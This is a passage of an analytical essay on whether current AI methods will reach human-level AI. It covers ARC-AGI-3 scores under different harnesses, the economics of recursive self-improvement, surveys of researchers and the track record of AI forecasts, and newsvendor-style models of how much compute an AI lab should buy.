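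Amodei's main doubt is about tasks that can't be checked automatically. He says Anthropic already sees models generalise substantially from checkable tasks to others, and he is almost sure this will continue. But he can imagine models mastering every checkable task and only some of the rest. This would fit Sutskever's account fairly well, and it would hurt a lab whose revenue forecast assumed that models could do whole jobs.

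Marcus reaches a similar conclusion by considering reliability. If each step of a job succeeds 99% of the time and one error ruins the result, a job of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. Marcus thinks neural networks need help from conventional software, which follows explicit rules and so doesn't fail in this way. He accepts that AI systems have improved, but denies that larger networks account for all of the improvement or will be reliable enough by themselves.

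The calculation assumes that the model never notices a mistake, but coding agents run tests and try again. It also implies that a small gain in reliability per step makes much longer jobs possible, which fits the growth in METR's 80% horizons. Neither point helps much with mistakes that no test catches.

### The ARC-AGI tests

The nonprofit ARC Prize runs tests meant to measure the ability the sceptics consider missing. It defines AGI as a system that could learn anything a person can, just as efficiently. In ARC-AGI-1, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, and leading models initially scored in single digits. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, at 52 cents a puzzle, according to Mowshowitz's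 *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, guess the goal, work out the rules and plan. People can solve all the games. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the score also depends on how many actions the player takes, because actions measure how much experience it needed. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, out of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize didn't select for skill at puzzles.

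The best model scored 0.5% in the spring. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes between requests, but it must select what to record. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer designed. For Astra, it retains the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories so they fit.

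| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (2026) points out that the 7.8% came from a different harness, the Standard one, so the comparison is invalid. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much retained reasoning and compaction affected its existing models' scores. Astra still roughly doubled the best July score on the Standard harness, which is the fair comparison between companies.

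The gap between the two harnesses seems to come largely from memory. Astra did far better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning and only its own notes. This supports Amodei's claim that a model can learn a lot within a context, if that context is preserved. It also gives some support to Sutton's side, because a system that stored what it learned in its weights wouldn't depend on a harness to preserve it.

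Sceptics can no longer deny that a language model can build a working model of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it. As Astra played each game, it recorded the rules in a compact notation that it devised along the way. With the adapter, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to continue to use fewer actions than AI. In another set-up, which let it run code, it wrote its own search programs and planners. Marcus could fairly say that this shows the value of conventional software, although a neural network wrote it.

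The result leaves other objections unanswered. Astra was efficient only when playing the games, and its training used far more data than any person sees, so the puzzle about sample efficiency remains. Its weights didn't change during play, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most jobs. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

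### How AI research could feed on itself

The case for a speed-up starts with the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design a still better machine. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. This process is now called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which the improvements from one round increase the capacity to make the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people, AI agents, automatic tests and data centres could form the loop together, so it needn't involve one program rewriting itself.

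Good's "unquestionably" was too strong. AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down if new ideas became harder to find fast enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers or training compute. Their basic model has two variables. A is the efficiency of a lab's algorithms, and C is the capability of the resulting models. The condition is

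a + b × c > 1

Here a is the percentage change in the rate of new algorithmic improvements when A rises by 1%, with researchers and model capability held fixed. It is low when earlier discoveries have used up the easy ideas. The other two terms describe the feedback through AI: a 1% rise in A raises C by c%, and each 1% rise in C increases the rate of improvements by b%. When the total, a + bc, exceeds 1, a 1% gain in efficiency raises the yearly improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate increases. In most industries a alone is well below 1, which is why they need ever more researchers to maintain steady growth.

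Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and total research effort have each tripled every year, and they estimate that tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points have to make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point. They estimate the actual gain at around 9% per point, based on the speed-ups that AI engineers report. At that rate, seven points would nearly double research productivity, which is less than the required tripling.

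The comparison of 15% with 9% is easy to overturn. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho thinks likely, and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop already sustains itself. But once growth in training compute is included, those assumptions also imply that the index should be rising by about 25 points a year. Epoch observes 14, so at least one of the figures is probably wrong. Labs have also been giving much more compute to AI agents that do research, so total effort may be growing faster than threefold. If it is, the return on that effort is lower and the threshold is higher.

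The 9% is even less certain because it depends on what engineers say about their own productivity. Patel reminded Amodei of an experiment in which experienced programmers felt faster with AI tools but were about 20% less productive. Amodei said Anthropic's gains were unmistakable and estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15% to 20% in February 2026, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. If the index rose about seven points in those six months, his figures imply a gain of less than 2% per point. That value may well have increased since then, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

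### What slows the loop

Speeding up one part of a process has limited effect if the rest stays slow, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the team works only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic's engineers, for example, now struggle to review all the code that Claude produces, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Experiments could be the next constraint, since researchers would still have to wait for chips to run them on.

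The same limit applies to algorithms. If the low-level programs that run a model use half of a chip's capacity, perfecting them can at most double efficiency. AI might therefore speed up progress only until it has made the easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as making inference faster, and smaller gains in designing new architectures. If Sutskever is right that AI needs a new principle of learning, the feedback would help least with finding it.

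Acceleration could also be narrow. Systems might become much better at optimising AI algorithms, as well as at mathematics and some programming, while improving only slowly at the work most customers pay for. A lab's revenue would then disappoint despite rapid gains in its research metrics. Conversely, commercial success is enough to create a feedback loop even if AI does none of the research, because better models bring in money that buys compute for training better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that this is already happening inside AI companies.

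### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in a test of published papers in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Anthropic's later R&D Automation Index estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings.

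Even an accurate index of this kind would measure participation, which can rise without changing the pace of progress. Measures of output have the same weakness. The amount of code that each Anthropic engineer merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, yet Amodei himself calls the share of code that AI writes a very weak measure of productivity. Patel also argued that if a good coding model greatly speeds up research, the lab with the best one should pull ahead, but the leading labs kept changing places. Amodei answered that the advantage had been too small to notice until recently, and that competitors also use Anthropic's models.

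Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at the company doesn't clearly contradict this, since the margin of error extended well below a doubling.

Even a clear doubling wouldn't prove that the process sustains itself. On Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9%, each algorithmic improvement eventually leads to further improvements about 0.6 times as large, which lead to others 0.6 times as large again, for a total of about 2.4 times the original gain. Feedback well below the threshold could therefore more than double the effect of a lab's research and still die out if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing.

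Steady progress so far does not rule out a stall, because an S-curve also looks straight in the middle. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. A proper test would hold researchers and compute constant and check whether progress still accelerated, but no leading lab is going to stop buying chips to run it.

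Cunningham and colleagues instead ask labs to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A lab can already collect these figures internally. It would then have a much better estimate than outsiders of its distance from the threshold, and could revise its compute orders as that distance changed.

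## Surveys of researchers and the record of their forecasts

A lab that can't determine whether present methods are enough for human-level AI may want to know what most researchers think. Several organisations have surveyed hundreds or thousands of them, and the answers differ by decades. The organisations asked different people different questions, which explains some but not all of the spread.

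### Do researchers think scaling is enough?

Sceptics often quote a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey was conducted for a report on the future of the field and had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students.

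Press accounts often describe this result as being only about language models. The Decoder's headline was *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, and Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's doubts about language models. But the question covered all current approaches, so the answer is more pessimistic than the headlines suggest. Someone who thought language models would fail alone but succeed in combination with today's RL and robotics should have answered "likely". However, the question set no date, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect a new method to produce AGI soon.

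The 76% may also represent fewer people than it seems to. Respondents chose which of the report's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems that act in the physical world). If the AGI theme attracted a share in that range, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who had picked the topic. Many respondents also already favoured other methods. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic techniques, which manipulate explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

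Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked a similar question in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey run in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They analysed answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible, of whom 73% were academics. Only 17% agreed that, with resources that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" would be enough to solve any important real-world problem in NLP.

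The word "any" makes this statement easy to reject, since one exception is enough. Yet 57% of the same respondents agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards AGI. A majority therefore accepted something like continued growth, though a much larger majority rejected the claim that scaling is sufficient.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess what percentage of their peers would agree with each statement. For the statement on scaling, the average guess was 47%, nearly three times the true share and the largest error in the survey. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses did worst on average. A lab that judges the consensus by conference conversations or social media could easily overestimate support for scaling in the same way.

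A small recent poll by a commercial outlet suggests less scepticism. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research, as reported in Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19% said that current methods are enough and 26% said that they might be. Yet 66% said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 of the 103 must have been in both the 52% and the 66%, so some respondents who think AGI needs a breakthrough still expect it soon or think it already exists.

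### When do they expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts, a research project, has run the longest series of surveys, questioning authors at leading AI venues since 2016. For the latest round, in December 2024, it sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Respondents estimated when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

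All three revisions brought the date closer, and most of the change came after ChatGPT's release. Forecasters who already took account of everything they knew would be about as likely to move a date later as earlier. Three revisions are few, but they suggest that respondents had been reacting to progress more than anticipating it. The answers behind the 2042 estimate were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026.

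The wording of the question makes an even larger difference. In the same survey, the forecast date by which machines could automate every *occupation* was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every *task*. This is odd, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors can't fully explain the gap. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the answers to the two questions and showing the whole range of responses instead of one headline date. A plain average of the two dates would be 2070.

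The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In April and May 2026, it asked how likely it was that most panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. It defined AGI as AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 80%, according to the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) expects it in 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80% by the 50% chance that a median date of 2050 implies gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates their confidence.

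The Institute had earlier reported that the panel gave a 23% probability to "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but it had actually asked experts to predict what share of panellists would later choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. After a reader criticised this, the Institute restored the original wording, as a comment on *Introducing LEAP* describes. The two quantities can differ greatly. For example, an expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing no chance that a majority would choose it.

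Metaculus, a public forecasting site, defines its "first general AI system" by a list of tests, including a long conversation test and the assembly of a model car. The table compares the site's median date with the others and includes an online survey from early 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes that survey, whose participants mostly expected AGI soon.

| Who answered, and when | What has to happen | Central date |
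|---|---|---|
| Cybernews poll, October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |
| Online forecasting survey, early 2025 | AI beats people at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a fixed list of tests | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if by 2100 |
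| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

Definitions account for part of the spread, since a robot that can do any physical job is harder to build than a chatbot that can do most desk work. But they can't explain why the online forecasters said 2030 and the Institute's experts said 2050. Both definitions concern cognitive work, and the online survey's is, if anything, stricter. The Institute's experts also answered a year later, after more progress. Some of the gap may come from asking when a panel will agree that AGI exists, since panels can be slow to agree. Much of the rest is probably real disagreement between people who follow AI forecasting closely and a broader group of specialists.

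The AI Impacts survey sample probably has too few researchers from leading labs, because it is drawn from published authors and those labs now publish less. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) checked for participation bias in the 2023 round, but a check of who replied can't detect people who were never invited.

Even a perfect sample of researchers would measure only opinion. Researchers read the same papers and try the same products, so a thousand matching answers are much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones. A lab also can't learn from a median date which input will run short or which technique to fund.

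### Forecasts that people can now check

Forecasters have badly underestimated progress on benchmarks. In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasts of several benchmark scores. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MMLU, an exam-style test, they expected 57.1%, and the best model scored 67.5%.

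In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42. The experts' forecast was closer but still far too low. In 2026 the Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

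The online forecasters of early 2025 did better. According to AI Futures Project, their combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. They had the advantage of extending several years of steady trends and looking only one year ahead.

Company leaders and famous researchers have made the opposite error. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, of which five had come due by September 2026. Only the forecast of an Olympiad medal came true. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wrongly predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Three forecasts for 2025 also failed. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of the year, and Altman that AI agents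 would join the workforce. The failing grade for Altman's forecast is debatable, because programmers were already using coding agents that year.

Amodei's forecast was much less wrong about Anthropic, his own company, than about the world. AI systems wrote over 80% of the code approved at Anthropic in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The Decoder later reported that the share had passed 90%.

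| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022 | 2021 | 50.3% | 38 points too low |
| Best MMLU score of 57.1% by June 2022 | 2021 | 67.5% | 10 points too low |
| 2.3% (superforecasters) or 8.6% (experts) chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2022 | Gold standard in July 2025 | Gave odds of about 1 in 43 and 1 in 12 to what happened |
| Radiologists obsolete by 2021 | 2016 | Not met | At least 5 years too early |
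| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | 2024 | Not met | Length of delay unknown |
| AI writes 90% of code in 2025 | 2025 | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | At least 5 months too early at Anthropic, more elsewhere |
| Pace of progress in the *AI 2027* scenario | April 2025 | About 65% of that pace during 2025 | Scenario about 1.5 times too fast |

The forecasts of test scores were too low, and most forecasts of AI's effect on work were too high. This fits the gap between benchmarks and finished work, although the forecasters who underestimated revenue in 2025 are an exception. Nobody can calculate an average bias from a table like this, because people remember and record the most striking errors. AI Forecast Ledger, for example, deliberately logs the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold.

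### Dates that moved later and back again

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI agents that fully automate coding and AI research by 2027 and set off an intelligence explosion. Many readers took it for more of a forecast than it was. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 by publication, but he and his co-authors kept 2027 because it was still his modal year, the single most likely one. A median can fall well after the mode when there is a long tail of later possibilities.

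In December 2025, the same group replaced its forecasting model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Several newspapers exaggerated the delay by comparing the most likely year in the old forecast with the median year in the new one, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

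In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo's group estimated that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development that the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three years.

After lengthening its timelines, AI Futures Project had slightly shortened them again by the middle of 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update the group published that November, whose title includes the words "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Within a year, careful forecasters had moved the date several years later and then earlier by about as much. The first revision looked reasonable at the time, so the second may not last any longer.

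Forecasters on Metaculus have also changed direction. In 2020 they put general AI about 50 years away, and by the end of 2024 their median date was around 2031, according to a 2025 review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. By July 2026 the median had moved later, to October 2032. This change doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong, because nobody can score it until the system arrives.

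### Whose judgement should a lab weigh?

Lab employees see results months before anyone else, and this seems to have affected forecasts in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI said their internal progress was speeding up, but many outside forecasters shortened their timelines only after METR had examined Anthropic's data. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, argues that they should have done so months earlier, though he also thinks some then overreacted. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

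Labs also have a large stake in what people believe, because predictions of imminent AGI help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending, as Fortune notes. In early 2025 Amodei said that AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A year later he made a later and looser forecast, giving nearly even odds for his "country of geniuses" within one to three years. Some dates are goals rather than forecasts. Altman said that OpenAI had an internal goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 but might completely fail to reach it, as HotNews.ro reports.

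*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by Anthropic in which 91% of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Inside knowledge is only one possible reason for this. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, and many of the staff do work that suits AI unusually well. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. The staff may be wrong to expect the same effect in other jobs, even if they are right about their own.

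Outsiders have less money at stake, but they aren't neutral either. Academics whose methods compete with scaling for funding and attention stand to gain if scaling disappoints. In the 2022 survey of NLP researchers, 82% of academics said private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. More than 72% of all respondents thought the field focused too much on scale.

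A lab should therefore treat its own researchers as the best source on what the next model will do, provided they write down their forecasts before the results arrive, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. It should give more weight to customers' own views on how quickly they will change the way they work, because company leaders have tended to expect these changes too soon.

Neither group has a track record on the date of AGI, and good short-term forecasts don't give them one. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared participants in the online survey who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on 2025, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who disagree by decades about AGI can make nearly the same forecasts for next year's benchmarks, so a lab can't use those forecasts to decide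 whose AGI date to trust.

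## Models of how much compute to buy under uncertainty

A lab has to reserve data-centre capacity a year or two before using it, so it can't wait for forecasters to agree. Even if it is sure its models will improve, it has to guess how much customers will pay for them when the capacity opens, and whether it could survive being wrong. A few simple economic models show how much these guesses matter.

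### Amodei's argument for caution

In February 2026, Amodei explained to Patel how he thinks about the size of Anthropic's compute orders. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually. On that trend, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. A lab that trusted the trend could order $1 trillion of compute a year from the end of 2027, a commitment of $5 trillion over five years. But if growth came a year late, revenue at the end of 2027 would be $100 billion, a tenth of what the lab had counted on. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion, a quarter of what the lab had counted on.

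The delay could come from the technology or, as Amodei thought more likely, from customers taking years to adopt it, but the bill would be the same. He therefore aimed to support hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue, not trillions, and accepted the risk that demand would exceed Anthropic's capacity. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* describes an earlier interview in which he said Anthropic wanted to buy only what it could pay for even in a 10th-percentile scenario, where only a tenth of outcomes would be worse.

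His example of a lab ruined by buying $1 trillion of compute and taking in $800 billion exaggerates the danger, because it assumes the lab spends all of its expected revenue on compute. The imaginary lab he described later in the conversation spends two thirds of its expected revenue on compute, so it would break even if revenue came in a third below forecast. Revenue at a quarter or a tenth of the forecast would still ruin it.

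Patel objected that this caution seemed to suit someone who thought trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away. People earn roughly $50 trillion a year in wages, and he said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run an actual country of geniuses. If banks and drug companies were slow to use the geniuses, they could start their own companies. He argued that even on Amodei's longest timeline, a lab should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029.

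Amodei estimated in reply that the industry as a whole was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that amount each year, which would bring it to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his estimate of $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt per year, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. The industry was therefore already building roughly as much as Patel thought a believer should want.

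Amodei's caution about buying compute fits his stated dates. In his slow scenario, the AI geniuses arrive in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030. A lab that bought enough compute for trillions in revenue in 2027 would pay for two or three years of mostly unsold capacity. Whether it should take that risk depends on the odds and on its reserves.

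### Buying before demand is known

Deciding how much compute to buy before knowing demand is an example of what economists call the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller has to buy the day's papers before knowing how many customers will come, and unsold papers are worthless by the evening. Unused computing capacity also loses its value, because nobody can store an idle hour on a chip and sell it later.

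Suppose a unit of capacity costs c and earns revenue r if a customer uses it. The lab buys Q units, and demand turns out to be D units. One more unit costs c for certain but earns r only if demand exceeds Q, so it is worth buying as long as r × P(D > Q) is greater than c. The lab should therefore stop when

P(D ≤ Q) = 1 − c/r

The lab should buy compute until the chance that its capacity covers demand equals one minus the ratio of cost to revenue. A forecast of capability affects how much it should buy only by changing the odds of each level of demand.

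In an example with invented numbers, a lab has revenue of $10 billion now. There is a 30% chance that demand in two years will be $90 billion (threefold growth each year), a 50% chance that it will be $250 billion (fivefold) and a 20% chance that it will be $1 trillion (tenfold). Each $1 of compute for serving customers supports $3 of revenue.

| Demand the lab buys for | Cost | Profit if demand is $90bn | Profit if demand is $250bn | Profit if demand is $1,000bn | Expected profit |
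|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $90bn | $30bn | $60bn | $60bn | $60bn | $60bn |
| $250bn | $83bn | $7bn | $167bn | $167bn | $119bn |
| $1,000bn | $333bn | −$243bn | −$83bn | $667bn | $19bn |

Compute costs one third of the revenue it can earn, so the lab should buy just enough to have at least a two-thirds chance of covering demand. Capacity for $90 billion of demand gives it only a 30% chance, while capacity for $250 billion gives it 80%, so it should buy capacity for $250 billion. That is well below the average demand of $352 billion, because the average includes an unlikely boom that would be expensive to prepare for.

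Buying for $1 trillion would be best only if the chance of that much demand exceeded one third. A lab that is 90% sure its models will be good enough in time would still need at least a 37% chance that customers would spend $1 trillion on such models within the two years. So a lab can be very confident about capability and still be right not to buy for the top of the trend.

The basic rule leaves out some costs of buying too little. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes risks on both sides, including that a firm that buys too little may frustrate its users and lose them to competitors. In the example, buying for $1 trillion would be the best choice if each dollar of demand the lab turned away also cost it more than 67 cents of later profit.

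The rule also treats unused capacity as worthless, although a lab can use spare chips for research. If each spare unit is worth s to the lab, the condition becomes

P(D ≤ Q) = (r − c)/(r − s)

With the numbers above, buying for $1 trillion becomes the best choice once a spare dollar of compute is worth more than 50 cents as research. Much of the dispute between Amodei and Patel is about this value. The value could be very high if the chips can run thousands of brilliant AI researchers. Amodei doubted that a lab would gain much more from $1 trillion of compute a year than from $300 billion.

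But even valuable research doesn't bring in money in time to pay this year's bill. The lab could rent out its spare chips, though if demand for AI had fallen short of expectations across the industry, its rivals would probably be trying to do the same.

### Research compute and the risk of ruin

The example so far covers only the compute that serves customers. If the lab buys an equal amount for research, as Amodei's imaginary lab does, it pays $2 for every $3 of revenue it can support. It should now stop buying once it has a one-third chance of covering demand. Capacity for $90 billion gives it a 30% chance, which is slightly too low, so capacity for $250 billion is still the best of the three purchases. But the expected profit from that purchase is now only $35 billion, compared with $30 billion from the smallest one. Buying capacity for $1 trillion would lose $315 billion on average.

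The middle purchase also carries a serious risk. The compute costs $167 billion, and there is a 30% chance that revenue will be only $90 billion, which would leave the lab with a $77 billion loss. Revenue at the 10th percentile is therefore $90 billion, so under Amodei's 10th-percentile rule the lab could make this purchase only if it had at least $77 billion in reserves. A lab with no reserves could spend at most $90 billion on compute. Half of that compute would serve up to $135 billion of demand, and the lab's expected profit would be about $32 billion.

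In this case, the lab gives up less than $4 billion of expected profit to avoid a 30% chance of ruin. Avoiding that risk costs so little mainly because the larger purchase was barely worth making. If the chance of the lowest demand were 15% and that of the middle demand 65%, the same limit would cost the lab $21 billion of expected profit.

The limit also depends on who is buying. Amazon planned to spend $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, but its other large businesses could absorb a loss. A lab that sells only AI has to rely on its margins, its reserves and its investors' patience. Amodei argued that Anthropic's business customers gave it better margins and steadier revenue than a consumer company would have. Better margins lower the ratio of cost to revenue, which justifies a larger purchase, and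 they leave more room for a bad forecast.

### How much compute should go to research

Amodei's imaginary lab pays $100 billion a year for compute. Half the compute serves customers and supports $150 billion of revenue, and the other half goes to research. The lab therefore makes $50 billion in profit. Amodei stressed that the figures were stylised and weren't Anthropic's.

If demand is only $90 billion instead of $150 billion, serving customers takes $30 billion of compute. That leaves $70 billion for research, and the lab loses $10 billion. If demand is $210 billion, only $30 billion is left for research, but the lab makes $110 billion. High profits may therefore mean that the lab bought too little compute, and a loss may mean that it bought too much.

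Patel asked why a lab that expected fast progress wouldn't spend more than half of its compute budget on research. Amodei replied that the returns are logarithmic. Raising research from $50 billion to $70 billion multiplies it by 1.4, which adds about half as much capability as doubling it would. If customers wanted that compute, the lab would lose $60 billion of revenue and its profit would become a $10 billion loss. Adding the same $20 billion to a research budget of $5 billion would multiply it by five and add almost five times as much capability as the move from $50 billion to $70 billion.

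A lab that did no research would soon lose its customers to better models. One that served no customers would have no revenue and would struggle to raise money for the next year's compute. The best share therefore lies somewhere in between, but the logarithm doesn't put it at half. Let S be spending on compute for customers, R spending on research compute and p the revenue per dollar of S. Suppose that raising the logarithm of R by one unit raises p by a fraction e. Moving a dollar from customers to research loses p and gains epS/R, and these are equal when

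R/S = e, so the research share is e/(1 + e)

The best share is half only if e is 1, which means that doubling research compute would raise revenue per dollar of serving compute by 69%. If doubling it raised revenue by only 10%, the best share would be about 13%. So Amodei's figure of half also requires customers to pay much more for better models.

*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) gives a fuller model of this kind, in which a firm chooses how much data and compute to use for training, and a better LLM increases demand for its tokens. It assumes that the firm is a monopoly, which leaves out competition, a strong reason to do research. Patel thinks a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for about two months before it lost its margins to a rival.

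Amodei thinks this constant investment hides a profitable business. In another stylised example, a model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion while using $1 billion of compute to serve customers, so it earns $2 billion over its life. But in the year that revenue comes in, the lab also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion. Amodei expects profits once training budgets level off, which they eventually must, because compute is growing threefold a year by his estimate, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow only 10% to 20%. He expects three or four large competitors, as in cloud computing, with moderate margins protected by the high cost of entry.

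Safety research has to use the same chips as customers and capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking the compute from customers with taking it from capability research. Only taking it from capability research delays new capabilities. The delay gives safety researchers more time but postpones the services that better models would provide. Which source results in a smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain from those models.

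### How long a training run should last

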